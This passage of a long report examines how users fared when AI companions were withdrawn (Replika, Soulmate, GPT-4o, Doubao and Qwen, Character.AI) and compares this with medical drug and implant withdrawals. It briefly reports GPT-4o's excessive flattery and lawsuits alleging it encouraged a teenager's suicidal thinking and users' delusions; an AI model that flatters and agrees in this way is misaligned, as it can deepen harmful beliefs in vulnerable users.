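The share of negative posts rose by 25 percentage points in the Replika forum and 13 in the ChatGPT forum. Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss became more common in both. The larger rise in negative posts among Replika users makes sense, because people use that app for relationships, whereas many ChatGPT users want help with code or email.

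The last row covers only posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of Replika's users were in crisis. The team looked for words such as "depressed" and "can't cope" and did not assess anyone clinically. People also post more when they are angry, which can raise the share of negative posts even if most users are content.

The 30-day window ended before Luka restored the old version of Replika, so the study also doesn't show whether restoration helped. Paying ChatGPT users got GPT-4o back after two days, yet a third of that month's posts were negative. Some of those posts probably came from free users, who never got the model back, and others from people who simply thought GPT-5 performed worse.

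### The closure of Soulmate

Soulmate closed in September 2023 with about a week's notice. Do and colleagues found no sign that the company helped users move elsewhere, for example by letting them export their conversations. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, collected written answers from 58 users around the time of the closure and published the results in 2024. Most described a complicated loss, both emotional and technical. Many called it a death, literally or figuratively, and some held digital funerals.

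*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) explains that how people coped depended on what they thought their companion was. Those who thought of it as an idea or a set of data could try to "reincarnate" it on another service by describing its personality and history to a new chatbot, while those who believed it existed only inside the Soulmate app could not, and had to grieve.

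Fifty-eight volunteers can't show how common either reaction was, and people who felt nothing had little reason to answer. Banks also didn't compare users who had a week's warning with users who had none. In a later experiment cited by Do and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found that people felt less loss if they were warned that an immersive AI conversation was about to end, particularly if they were strongly attached. That is encouraging, but the end of one experimental session is a much smaller loss than losing a companion someone has talked to for a year.

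### GPT-4o goes and comes back

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and users soon came to know it for its warmth and eagerness to please. An update in April 2025 made the model so flattering that OpenAI reversed the update within days.

OpenAI meant GPT-5 to be more capable and to flatter users less. It had promoted the launch, but many users did not know they would lose GPT-4o the same day. *Your 5 is Not My 4o* (Lin, 2025) collected reactions from X, Reddit and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. One person had cried all day, and others could not eat. A neurodivergent user had valued GPT-4o as a space that adapted to their way of thinking. Many complaints were practical. People found GPT-5 less creative and worse at following subtle requests. Some GPT-5 users replied that the complainers were lonely people who did no real work with ChatGPT.

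On 8 August, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an interviewer that some users wanted a "yes man", and he warned against unhealthy reliance on AI for psychological support. But three days later he wrote on X that suddenly removing models people "depended on in their workflows was a mistake". OpenAI had already restored GPT-4o for Plus and Team subscribers on 9 August. Altman also promised users plenty of notice if the company ever retired the model.

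### The final retirement

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its style and warmth. It had since used their feedback to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI said that nearly everyone had moved to GPT-5.2 and that retiring old models would let it concentrate on the ones most people used. It acknowledged that some users would find the loss frustrating.

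Those users had 15 days' notice, less than other customers got. In November 2025 OpenAI emailed developers that it would remove one version, chatgpt-4o-latest, from the developer interface on 16 February, about three months later. The company had not yet announced a date for ordinary ChatGPT users, VentureBeat reported. Business and education customers had nine weeks, because they could keep using GPT-4o in custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Individual subscribers, who had the least notice, seem more likely than a company's staff to have used the model as a companion.

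Users protested again in early February, when thousands of messages about GPT-4o arrived during a live podcast with Altman, Fortune (2026) reported. Altman said that relationships with chatbots were something "we got to worry about more", but OpenAI did not change the model's retirement date.

Users kept their old conversations, but newer models answered any further messages in them. A person could reread two years of conversation with a companion, then reply and get an answer in a different style. Some users had to adjust twice, because OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March, less than four weeks after GPT-4o. GPT-5.1 was one of the two models OpenAI said it had improved in response to GPT-4o's users.

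### How many people 0.1% is

OpenAI justified the timing partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, and more than 900 million by February 2026. If the percentage refers to weekly users, between 700,000 and 900,000 people chose the model on a typical day. The number was lower if it refers to daily users.

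The percentage also understates the model's popularity among people who could use it, because the total still includes free users, who had lost access in August. If one user in 20 had a subscription, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. Those subscribers had to pick GPT-4o from a menu because ChatGPT opened with a newer model. Someone who used it only at weekends would not appear in most days' figures.

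However, many of these people wanted GPT-4o for writing or other work and did not rely on it emotionally. OpenAI's rate of heightened attachment to ChatGPT implies about 1.35 million attached users. That is more than the number of people using GPT-4o on any one day, so some attached users were probably talking to other models. Anywhere from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand people may have lost a companion on 13 February, and we know of no figure that would narrow this range.

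### What the protesters wrote

Lai collected the English-language posts on X that carried the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025, a total of 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. She and a second researcher each read all of them, agreed on ten labels and applied them separately. A post could have several labels or none. The two researchers' agreement averaged 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

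About 27% of the posts showed relational attachment, meaning the writer treated GPT-4o as a friend, partner or source of comfort. About 13% showed dependence on the model for work or other practical tasks, and 6% showed both. One user, who called their companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another wished they had been able to say goodbye. A creative professional described losing a business partner without notice.

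Almost three-fifths of the posts received none of the ten labels. Among those that did receive one, about two-thirds showed relational attachment. The boundary between the two main groups is uncertain because the codebook lists one-sided emotional bonds with the model under practical dependence, next to productivity. The 13% may therefore include some people who were attached to GPT-4o and did little work with it.

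Lai also wanted to know why so many private disappointments became a campaign. She scored each post from 0 to 3 by how directly it described a loss of choice, with 3 for words such as "forced" or "imposed". She used a separate list of words to identify demands about rights, consent or a say in the company's decisions. These demands appeared in about 15% of posts that scored 0 to 2 and in 52% of posts that scored 3. The language of grief and friendship did not increase in the same way.

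Lai concludes that people protested about their rights because OpenAI had taken the choice away from them. This is plausible and fits posts such as "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." But only 31 posts had the top score, and the whole pattern depends on the 16 of them that demanded rights. Someone who writes that a company forced a change on them is already close to writing about rights, so the two word lists may partly measure the same thing. Lai calls the jump suggestive.

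The sample is also narrow. Ten accounts wrote 28% of the posts, and one of them wrote 79 posts. The sample leaves out people who preferred GPT-5, or who missed GPT-4o but didn't post about it. People on X write for an audience, and 231 of the 598 replies went to Altman's account, so many writers were trying to change his mind. The study is good evidence of what committed protesters said in the first week, but it can't show that 27% of GPT-4o's users were attached to it.

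### Where users went

*Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes how people respond when an update changes their ChatGPT companion. Some stay with ChatGPT and write instructions about how the companion should behave, while others move it to a different platform. In February 2026, people were advising one another on how to move their companions and most often recommended Anthropic's Claude, PC Gamer (2026) reported. In *Saving My AI Boyfriend*, lilyofarrell interviewed a woman who lost her companion, Barry, to an update and built her own platform to keep him.

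Moving a companion to another system is laborious because companies have no common export format, a gap that *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) also points out. The user must copy the persona, the shared history and perhaps some favorite conversations into a system that may handle them differently. This carries over the instructions and memories but not the model's weights. According to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*, an OpenAI developer has said that the company could not train another model with GPT-4o's character, because chance affects the personality that each training run produces. An imitation may satisfy someone who thinks of the companion as a set of memories and habits, but the person who wrote about Rui would see it as somebody else.

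The developer interface was a way to keep the actual model. A user with some technical skill could connect to GPT-4o through other software, pay for each message and paste in the old companion's instructions. OpenAI has been closing this route in stages:

- It planned to remove chatgpt-4o-latest on 16 February 2026, three days after GPT-4o left the app.
- It set 23 October for the earliest version of GPT-4o, from May 2024, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). OpenAI did switch off a group of older GPT-4 models that day, according to Batista (2026), in *Fim de uma era*.
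- It will shut down the main GPT-4o model on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). In late October a developer complained on OpenAI's community forum that the company had not given the notice it was supposed to give.

Anyone who moved a companion to the developer interface in February 2026 therefore gained at most 11 months.

The campaign was still going in October 2026, when users filled Altman's question-and-answer session on Reddit with requests for GPT-4o. One long-standing supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the weights of retired models under a suitable license, without the training data or methods. OpenAI would then not have to run GPT-4o itself, but it would lose any control over how people used a model that several families blame for a death.

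Poonsiriwong and colleagues offer one explanation for this persistence. They searched 307,717 posts from five Reddit forums about AI companions for accounts of endings. People who thought a change was reversible tended to get stuck in "fixing cycles", trying one remedy after another, while people who had ended the relationship themselves showed a greater sense of closure. GPT-4o's users had good reason to think OpenAI's decision was reversible, because the company had already reversed it once. The restoration spared many people a sudden loss in August but may also have made the final loss harder to accept.

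### How users fared afterwards

Nobody seems to have tracked the well-being of individual GPT-4o users after February 2026. The closest study is by Do and colleagues, who listed 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company changed or ended people's AI companions, including the changes at Replika, Soulmate and ChatGPT. For 19 of these, they had enough data to measure the reaction on Reddit, using 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 forums. They compared the 14 days after each change with the trend over the previous 90 days. They also used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for events that affected everybody, which De Freitas's simpler before-and-after comparison does not do.

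After an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%, although the uncertainty range for suicidal thoughts just includes no change. These increases are modest. If 10 in every 1,000 posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before a change, about 11 would afterwards. Stress then declined at a rate that would cancel the initial rise in about two weeks, which is also when the data end.

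When a company removed or restricted something that sustained the relationship, such as a particular model or romantic conversation, the odds of suicidal expression rose 46% more than after milder changes. When a company offered no practical help, such as exported chats or temporary access to the old version, the odds of loneliness rose 49% more than when it offered some. Notice made no clear difference to the immediate reaction, but signs of depression grew more over the following days when a company had not explained the change in advance. These comparisons are rough because there were only 19 events and each company's actions were scored only as done or not done.

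The figure for suicidal expression may also be too high. The researchers found such posts with software that detects word patterns typical of a Reddit forum for suicidal people. Protesters often wrote that a company was killing their companion, and the software could have misclassified some of those posts as suicidal. The researchers listed a change only if it had caused visible complaints or made a companion disappear completely, which would also tend to raise the figure. The results make it unlikely that the distress was confined to a few dramatic posts, but they don't show how many people were harmed or whether anyone was still unwell a month later.

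### Protection or needless injury

The case for removing GPT-4o begins with its tendency to flatter and agree with users, which can comfort someone who is grieving but can also encourage someone's belief that the neighbors are spying on them. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged their son's suicidal thinking and given him information about methods. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. Families and users filed seven more suits in November, several over suicides and others over delusions, alleging that the company had released GPT-4o despite warnings that it was dangerously flattering.

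If these allegations are right, making an exception for devoted users is a poor remedy. The people who most want to keep the model spend the most time with it, and they may be the last to notice that it is harming them. Their gratitude is real, but it doesn't prove that the model is good for them, because people misled by a flattering model would be grateful too.

Many users said GPT-4o had helped them, and there is no reason to assume they were all mistaken. One wrote that it had saved them from anxiety and depression. De Freitas, who has documented the grief, says attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient, but he worries that a company's decision can then hurt them. Lin similarly objects that Altman, by talking of delusion, treated ordinary feelings as an illness that a company had to correct.

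OpenAI's conduct also gives reason to doubt that it retired GPT-4o for safety. It restored the model within two days for paying users, kept it for business customers until April, and still sells it to developers. In its January announcement, OpenAI cited quality, usage and focus, and did not mention the lawsuits. Since the autumn of 2025 it had also been sending sensitive ChatGPT conversations to other models, which should have made GPT-4o less dangerous for the subscribers who still had it. Fear of further lawsuits may have influenced the decision, but the public cannot know.

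A comparison of similar people who used GPT-4o or another model over many months would settle the dispute, but nobody has published one. Court cases begin with the worst outcomes and #keep4o posts come from the most devoted users, so neither shows how the model affected the typical person who talked to it every evening.

We think OpenAI was entitled to retire GPT-4o and had good reason to stop offering it to new users. The removal in August 2025 was needlessly abrupt, as Altman more or less conceded. The retirement in February was better because users had some warning and kept their conversations, but 15 days is very little time to move a companion of nearly two years or find other support. OpenAI already planned to keep GPT-4o running inside ChatGPT for business customers until 3 April, so it could have given everyone the same date with little extra engineering. However, anyone the model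 was harming would then have been exposed to it for seven more weeks.

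## Doubao, Qwen and Character.AI: companions ended by rule and by bankruptcy

OpenAI chose when to retire GPT-4o, but the makers of Doubao and Qwen, two of China's most popular AI apps, ended their users' companions in July 2026, on the day new national rules took effect. Character.AI, an American company, filed for bankruptcy that October and put its users' companions up for sale. A year earlier, it had reduced teenagers' daily chat time before ending their access to chats altogether. No other company seems to have come as close to tapering access to a companion.

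### The Chinese rules

On 10 April 2026 five Chinese government agencies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction services. They took effect on 15 July. The Measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of talking to offer continuing emotional interaction. They don't apply to customer service bots, work assistants or study tools that involve no such interaction.

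According to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's full translation, Article 8 bars providers from catering to users so much that it induces dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) joins the two harms with "or" instead of "and". If the translation is right, a company could defend a companion that a man depends on, as long as he still sees his friends, but if Sixth Tone is right, his dependence alone could be a breach.

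Neither version bans companions for adults, and Article 6 encourages companies to develop companionship for the elderly. Only minors are barred outright from having virtual partners or relatives. The provider must remind adults of the time every two hours during continuous use. If a user seems too dependent, it must show a prominent notice that the replies come from an AI. If a user's life is in danger, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

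Articles 16 and 20 matter most when a service closes. Article 16 requires providers to let users copy or delete their chat records. Article 20 requires a provider that is stopping a service to tell users in advance or, if it can't, to publish a notice promptly. It sets no minimum notice period, so a company could apparently comply by telling users one day before it closed.

The Measures require hardly any care for users after the notice. Under Article 10, providers must set safety requirements for every stage of a service, including its end, but the article doesn't specify any. The duty to help a user in crisis applies while the company is providing the service, so it seems to end when the companion is withdrawn. The authorities set the date three months ahead, but the Measures created no program like the American Opioid Rapid Response Program to prepare local services for the people affected.

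### Two ways of closing

ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen are general-purpose assistants that also let users create characters, each with its own history, personality and voice. People modeled them on game characters, celebrities, former partners and dead relatives. Sixth Tone reports that Doubao had 26 million monthly users and more than 8 million characters in May 2024. By June 2026 it had 382 million users, but there is no newer count of the characters.

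Both companies ended the conversations on 15 July. Qwen shut its characters down immediately. Doubao kept user data until 15 October so that people could move their characters to Maoxiang, a companion app also owned by ByteDance.

Doubao's users therefore had three months to save their records and a place to take them. But they couldn't talk to their characters on Doubao during those months, so the break was as sudden for them as for Qwen's users. A real phase-out would have closed the feature to new users first and let existing ones keep talking until October.

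Users had little warning before July 15. In 冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026), a Chinese feature based on interviews with more than ten users, a graduate student called Xiaojing recalls opening the app on July 3 and finding the closure notice, which gave her 12 days. The companies had known since April when the rules would take effect. Another user, Zhan Wei, didn't learn of the closure until three days after it happened. She had just dealt with a death in her family and wanted to talk to her companion about it. The article doesn't name the app, but it describes an option to import chats into a separate app, which matches Doubao's arrangement.

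### What was lost in the move

Doubao advised users to save their chats as screenshots or shared text and to recreate their characters in Maoxiang. *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that users could not transfer a character complete with its memory. Those who tried to recreate their characters found that the voice, way of reasoning and memory were all different. These differences would be expected if the new app used a different model, different hidden instructions and a different method of retrieving old conversations.

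Even copying the chats was hard, because the platform offered no bulk export and users had to select messages one at a time. One woman, whom 冷杉RECORD calls Yezi, had 35,000 messages. At two seconds each, selecting them would have taken her more than 19 hours, so she paid to have them exported. Article 16 requires companies to offer a copying option, but it doesn't require the option to be practical for someone with two years of conversation.

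Xiaojing had talked to her companion for 673 days. It was a public character that another user had created, and the platform would not let her transfer any of their chats. She wrote down its personality and appearance as best she could and tried to rebuild it in other software, but she gave up because the replies made little sense.

Yezi did better. She condensed her messages into a few thousand characters of core memories and within days had a new version of her companion, which was modeled on a former boyfriend. The new version had no sense of time and no longer told her to go to bed. He also no longer seemed to have a life of his own, and talked only about what she brought up. She was still happy to have him back. Sixth Tone interviewed a woman surnamed Chen who had also modeled a companion on her ex-boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She moved it to Maoxiang, then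 paid for another version elsewhere, but neither felt the same. The two accounts are similar enough that they may describe the same woman, in which case her relief in mid-August had faded by September.

Outsiders provided some of the help the companies had not. Three days before the closure, Xue Hanlin, a graduate student at Peking University, published a free tool for exporting the chats. More than 200 people bookmarked his instructions, and dozens wrote that they had revived their companions.

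Others decided not to try moving their companions. Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong, thought her companion would no longer be the same one on another system. On the last evening, the companion asked for her beef stew. She told him to wait until she got home, and got an automatic message that he had been deleted. A month later she was still so distracted that she cut her hand while chopping vegetables and didn't notice.

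### Complaints and lawsuits

By mid-August users had filed nearly 1,000 complaints on consumer websites, according to 冷杉RECORD. Some refused to use the official transfer option and gave the replacement app bad reviews. One man had 500 grams of cow dung delivered to the platform founder's address. People also posted about suing the platform, but many of their updates were unverified, and it is unclear how far any case got. The platform had made no public reply.

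Many protesters denied relying on their companions emotionally. "We are defending our digital intellectual property," they wrote. They wanted outsiders to take them seriously, and admitting emotional dependence would also have supported the case for closure under the new rules. The complaints therefore don't show how many users had lost someone they confided in and how many had lost a character they had spent weeks designing.

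The evidence on how users fared comes from interviews. We know of no study that measured their health or daily functioning before and after 15 July, and journalists are more likely to hear from people who are still upset. The interviews also give mixed evidence on whether the closures were harmful. Chen created her companion to get over her ex, but it made her cling to him more. Another of Sixth Tone's interviewees, a student surnamed Li, had talked to hers for more than five hours a day and said it had pulled her out of self-doubt. Regulators could cite Chen's experience and protesters could cite Li's, but nobody knows whose was more typical.

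Chen Yu, who studies AI companionship at Fudan University, thinks people recover only when others acknowledge their grief. She told Sixth Tone that platforms should give users ways to mourn, save their memories and move their characters. Doubao offered limited versions of the last two.

### Why the companies went further than the rules

If the law allowed adults to have AI companions, it did not require Doubao and Qwen to remove them all. Neither company seems to have explained its decision in detail, so the reasons have to be inferred. 爱范儿 attributes Doubao's removal of its companions to product adjustment and pressure to comply.

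The fines were too small to be the main reason. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) in serious cases and reach 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health is harmed. But regulators can order a company to stop the service, and they can tell app stores to check that a companion app has had its safety assessment. A company whose assistant had 382 million users had far more to lose from a dispute with regulators than from a fine.

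Compliance would also have been difficult. The company would have had to identify every minor and keep them away from virtual partners, monitor millions of conversations for signs of dependence or crisis, and collect emergency contacts. It would also have needed a safety assessment, which is compulsory for any service with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Users had written the characters, so the company could not check a fixed list of them. All this work would have been for a side feature of a product that most people use for other things.

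Enforcement had already begun. *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots* (Maynard) describes a campaign in which Shanghai's internet regulator reported removing more than 14,000 user-made chatbots that broke the rules. Tencent removed the companions from its own assistant, Yuanbao, on 30 June, two weeks before it had to comply. After one large company had done this, rivals that kept their companions would have attracted more attention.

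ByteDance sent Doubao's users to Maoxiang, which is the best evidence that it did not think the rules banned companions for adults. A specialized app can build age checks and reminders around a single purpose, and if regulators shut it down, the main assistant keeps running. We think these advantages explain the closures better than the wording of Article 8 does. The companies were reducing a legal risk, and they lost little by removing a feature that some of their users valued highly.

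### Character.AI's stepped cut-off for teenagers

Character.AI lets users talk to characters that they or other people have created. On 29 October 2025, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, the company announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day and gradually lower that limit, according to Fortune (2025). It is unclear how many times the limit was lowered, or by how much. The company also introduced age checks and said it was developing other ways for teenagers to use the characters, such as making videos and stories.

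Everyone started with the same limit, so its effect depended on how much a teenager had been chatting. Someone who talked to a character for five hours a day would have lost three of those hours at once, while someone who talked for 20 minutes would have noticed nothing until the limit fell below that or chat ended. The first step may therefore have been the hardest for the heaviest users. Everyone also had the same final date, however they were coping. A taper suited to each person would have started from their usual time and slowed down if they became distressed.

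There was reason to worry that cutting teenagers off suddenly could harm them. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* describes a 14-year-old boy in Florida who had fallen in love with a chatbot and became despondent when his mother took away his phone. After his death, she came to see his state as a mixture of withdrawal symptoms and grief. This is her interpretation of a single death, and the chats themselves may have done much of the harm. But it helps explain why a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the state to warn the public that young people might harm themselves when the ban took effect. A spokesperson for Character.AI told KQED that the company was introducing the ban slowly and had consulted experts in teenagers' online safety.

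Giella (2026) confirms in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company removed open-ended chat for minors in 2025. We have no data on how those teenagers fared. Fortune and KQED reported before the final date, so they could describe only the plan and the fears about it. Even a count of crises that November would not show whether the steps had helped, because there was no similar group whose chats stopped overnight.

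The company stored users' conversations and, according to the state officials who later opposed its sale, gave risk scores to users it had flagged. It could have used these records to check whether signs of distress rose as the limit fell, and whether they rose most among the heaviest users. It is unclear whether anyone did. The company could not have learned from the records which teenagers had lied about their age to keep chatting or moved to another app with fewer safeguards, and those teenagers may have been at the greatest risk.

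### What Character.AI told users when it went bankrupt

On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, an American procedure that lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganizes or sells itself. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company had about 12 million monthly users but was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to 爱范儿, citing Reuters. The loss was only about 70 cents per user each month, but a companion service spends most on the people who talk to it longest, and many of Character.AI's users were young people with little money. Lawsuits also kept adding to the company's costs.

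The company told its users the same day, in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026):

- The service was still running, and they could use all of it "at this time".
- Paid subscriptions continued and billing was unchanged. If paid features changed, the company intended to tell subscribers beforehand.
- Its privacy policy still applied, and anyone could export their data or delete their account.
- It hoped to find a buyer that would keep the platform going. If it found none, it would close the platform. It expected the sale to take until the end of November or early December.

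This was much better than Second Sight's silence towards its implant patients. Users had at least six weeks' notice that their companions might disappear, were told honestly what the worst outcome could be, and could save their records. It is harder to judge whether the company should have kept billing subscribers. They were paying for a service they could still use, and their money helped keep it running. But the company said only that it "intended" to warn them of changes, and if it had closed, those who had paid in advance would have become creditors.

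An export saves conversations but doesn't let users continue them. The company did not promise that users could take their characters to another service, and some would have found the loss hard. 爱范儿 describes a study of 1,131 Character.AI users, 237 of whom donated 4,664 of their conversations. Those who used the app mainly for companionship, used it heavily and confided more in it tended to have lower well-being, particularly if they had few people around them. The study can't show whether the app made them unhappy or they turned to it because they already were. Users with few people around them would also have had less support if the app closed.

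### Disney's bid and the fight over the chats

Disney, the first bidder, offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. It was not trying to save the companions. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), which the court approved in November, gave other bidders until 24 November to compete with Disney or offer to buy the rest of the company, and set an auction for 1 December. If nobody had bought the platform, Disney could still have received its license while users lost their characters.

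On 14 November Character.AI chose an opening bid for the platform of $10 million in cash from a company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition. The company was registered in Delaware the day before, according to Hong (2026), *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. Character.AI asked the court to keep the financial backer's name secret. The judge refused, and the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Dupré (2026), *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

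The contract alarmed people who had confided in the characters. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, explains that the contract depended on a court order letting users' chats and account data pass to the buyer without anyone's further consent. Character.AI made promises in the contract about how it had handled consent, age checks and minors, but these lapsed once the sale closed. The buyer made no commitments about privacy or safety after the sale.

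The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject these terms, for reasons set out in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The sale covered the chats of more than 21 million American accounts, of which more than 2.1 million belonged to registered minors. Some people had written about self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts to characters that posed as therapists. The buyer could ignore requests to delete such records and could sell them again, although Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The attorneys general wanted any sale to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data.

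For adults, this demand conflicted with keeping the companions going. The most sensitive chats often make a companion feel like the same character, because they contain what the user has told it. If the court had removed them all, a woman who had talked to her character for two years about her divorce would have kept the character's name but lost everything stored about her. Approving the contract as written would have let her keep the companion, but a firm she had never heard of would have acquired an account of her marriage to use as it liked.

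Asking each user for consent would have avoided both results, at least for people who answered. For those who missed the message, storing the chats untouched for some months would have been safer than selling or deleting them immediately. Neither the contract nor the states' summary of their demands included this.

### The outcome so far

Smirks and Pangs won Character.AI's bankruptcy auction with a bid worth more than $32 million, over three times its opening offer. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney won its license for $20 million. Character.AI announced both results on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

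The platform's buyer will get the brand, the apps, the AI models and adult users' data. Character.AI told users they would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories without interruption. If that happens, the sale will preserve far more of a companion than Doubao's move to Maoxiang did, because the model, the character's instructions and the memories will stay together. The buyer could still change any of them later.

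The buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18 or the data in them. The states had asked for this, and it is the clearest improvement on the original plan. In its announcement, Character.AI did not say whether it would delete those accounts or how long their owners would have to save anything. These users had lost open-ended chat a year earlier, so their old conversations may be all that many of them have left. An adult whom the age check has wrongly classed as a minor could also lose a companion.

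Character.AI also said the buyer was committed to its "high safety and privacy standards", but it is unclear whether the final contract makes this a binding duty. As of early December, the court had not approved either sale. It had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete both sales around 31 December. If the winning bidder drops out, a second company, Immersive Holdings, can buy the platform instead.

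There are no outcome data for Character.AI's adult users yet, because none of them has lost a companion through the bankruptcy. It is also unclear how they coped with seven weeks of not knowing whether they would lose one. Even if the judge approves the sale, their companions may not be safe for long. The winning bid equals only about four months of losses at the rate the company reported in October, so the new owner will have to cut costs or raise more money from users. A court order shielding the new owner from claims over past chats would reduce its legal bills, but it would still have to pay for every conversation.

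## Where the medical comparison holds and where it fails

The table sets the medical cases beside the AI ones. "None reported" means that public accounts mention nothing of the kind.

| Case | Reason | Notice | Taper or abrupt stop | Exceptions | Who paid for later care | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argus II, 2019–20 | Cost, then lack of money | Letter promising support; none of the collapse | Abrupt | None | No money reserved; volunteers found parts | One user lost his vision for three months |
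| NeuroVista, 2013 | Lack of money | Unclear | Implant removed | One user kept hers longer | Unclear; no counseling | Lasting trauma for one user, relief for another |
| Autonomic Technologies, 2019 | Lack of money | None reported | Abrupt | None at first | Users coped alone | Severe pain returned for most |
| US opioid patients, after 2016 | Overdose deaths | Varied | Both | Left to doctors | Patients and insurers | Slightly more overdoses and crises |
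| Co-proxamol, 2005–07 | Overdose deaths | Three years | Phase-out | Named-patient supply | NHS | About 500 fewer suicides with the drug in six years |
| Propoxyphene, 2010 | Heart risk | None | Abrupt | None | Patients and insurers | No clear rise in recorded harm |
| Original OxyContin, 2010 | Misuse | None reported | Replaced at once | None | Nobody arranged treatment | Some users probably moved to heroin |
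| Amineptine, nomifensine, nefazodone | Abuse or injury | Unclear | Unclear | US generics of nefazodone | Unclear | Nobody followed the patients |
| Priadel, 2020 | Price | Six months | Company kept supplying it | Not needed | NHS, through higher prices | Still listed in 2026 |
| Alosetron, 2000 | Bowel injuries and deaths | None | Abrupt | Restricted return in 2002 | Patients and insurers | No deaths attributed to it from its return to mid-2008 |
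| Replika, 2023 | Regulator's concerns | None reported | Abrupt | Legacy access after some weeks | None reported | Negative posts nearly tripled |
| Soulmate, 2023 | Unclear | About a week | Abrupt | None | None reported | Some users grieved, some rebuilt |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | New model | None | Abrupt | Back in two days for some subscribers | None reported | Protests |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | Quality, usage, focus | 15 days | Abrupt | Business users until April | None reported | Nobody tracked users |
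| Doubao and Qwen, 2026 | New rules | About 12 days | Abrupt | None; Doubao kept data for three months | None reported | Distress in interviews |
| Character.AI teenagers, 2025 | Lawsuits over safety | 27 days | Shrinking daily limit | None | None reported | No data |
| Character.AI, 2026 | Bankruptcy | At least six weeks | Still running | Sale awaiting approval | Not yet needed | No adult has lost a companion through it |

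Medical regulators gave the longest notice when patients could safely wait, as with co-proxamol, and no notice when the drug was dangerous at ordinary doses, as with propoxyphene. OpenAI gave individual subscribers 15 days' notice of GPT-4o's final retirement, though none of its stated reasons was an emergency.

### What a taper would do

Tapering a drug gives the patient's body time to readapt, and with some antidepressants researchers can estimate how each dose reduction affects the serotonin transporters. Nobody can make a similar estimate for reducing someone's contact with an AI companion. It isn't even clear what would count as the dose, since a company could reduce the time users spend with the model, the number of messages or the warmth of the replies.

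*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) at least provides a dose-response curve for warmth. The researchers used a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts a model's internal activity towards a chosen trait. By adding or subtracting it at different strengths, they made five versions of one model, from cold and formal (−1) to intensely friendly (+1). They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

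Attachment peaked at a warmth of about +0.5 and was lower at +1, where the model's claims of feelings and experiences seem to have put people off. If the same curve applied to one person over time, a company that gradually reduced the warmth of an intensely affectionate companion would at first make its user more attached. The typical model released in 2025 scored about +0.28, so reducing its warmth should lower attachment from the start. These predictions about tapering are guesses, because each participant experienced only one level of warmth.

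We know of no trial that has compared cutting down on a chatbot with stopping at once, but there is some evidence on stopping. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day, and blocked 36 AI services in their browsers. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. Their emotional state did not measurably change. Two weeks after regaining access to AI, they were still less lonely than the one-day group.

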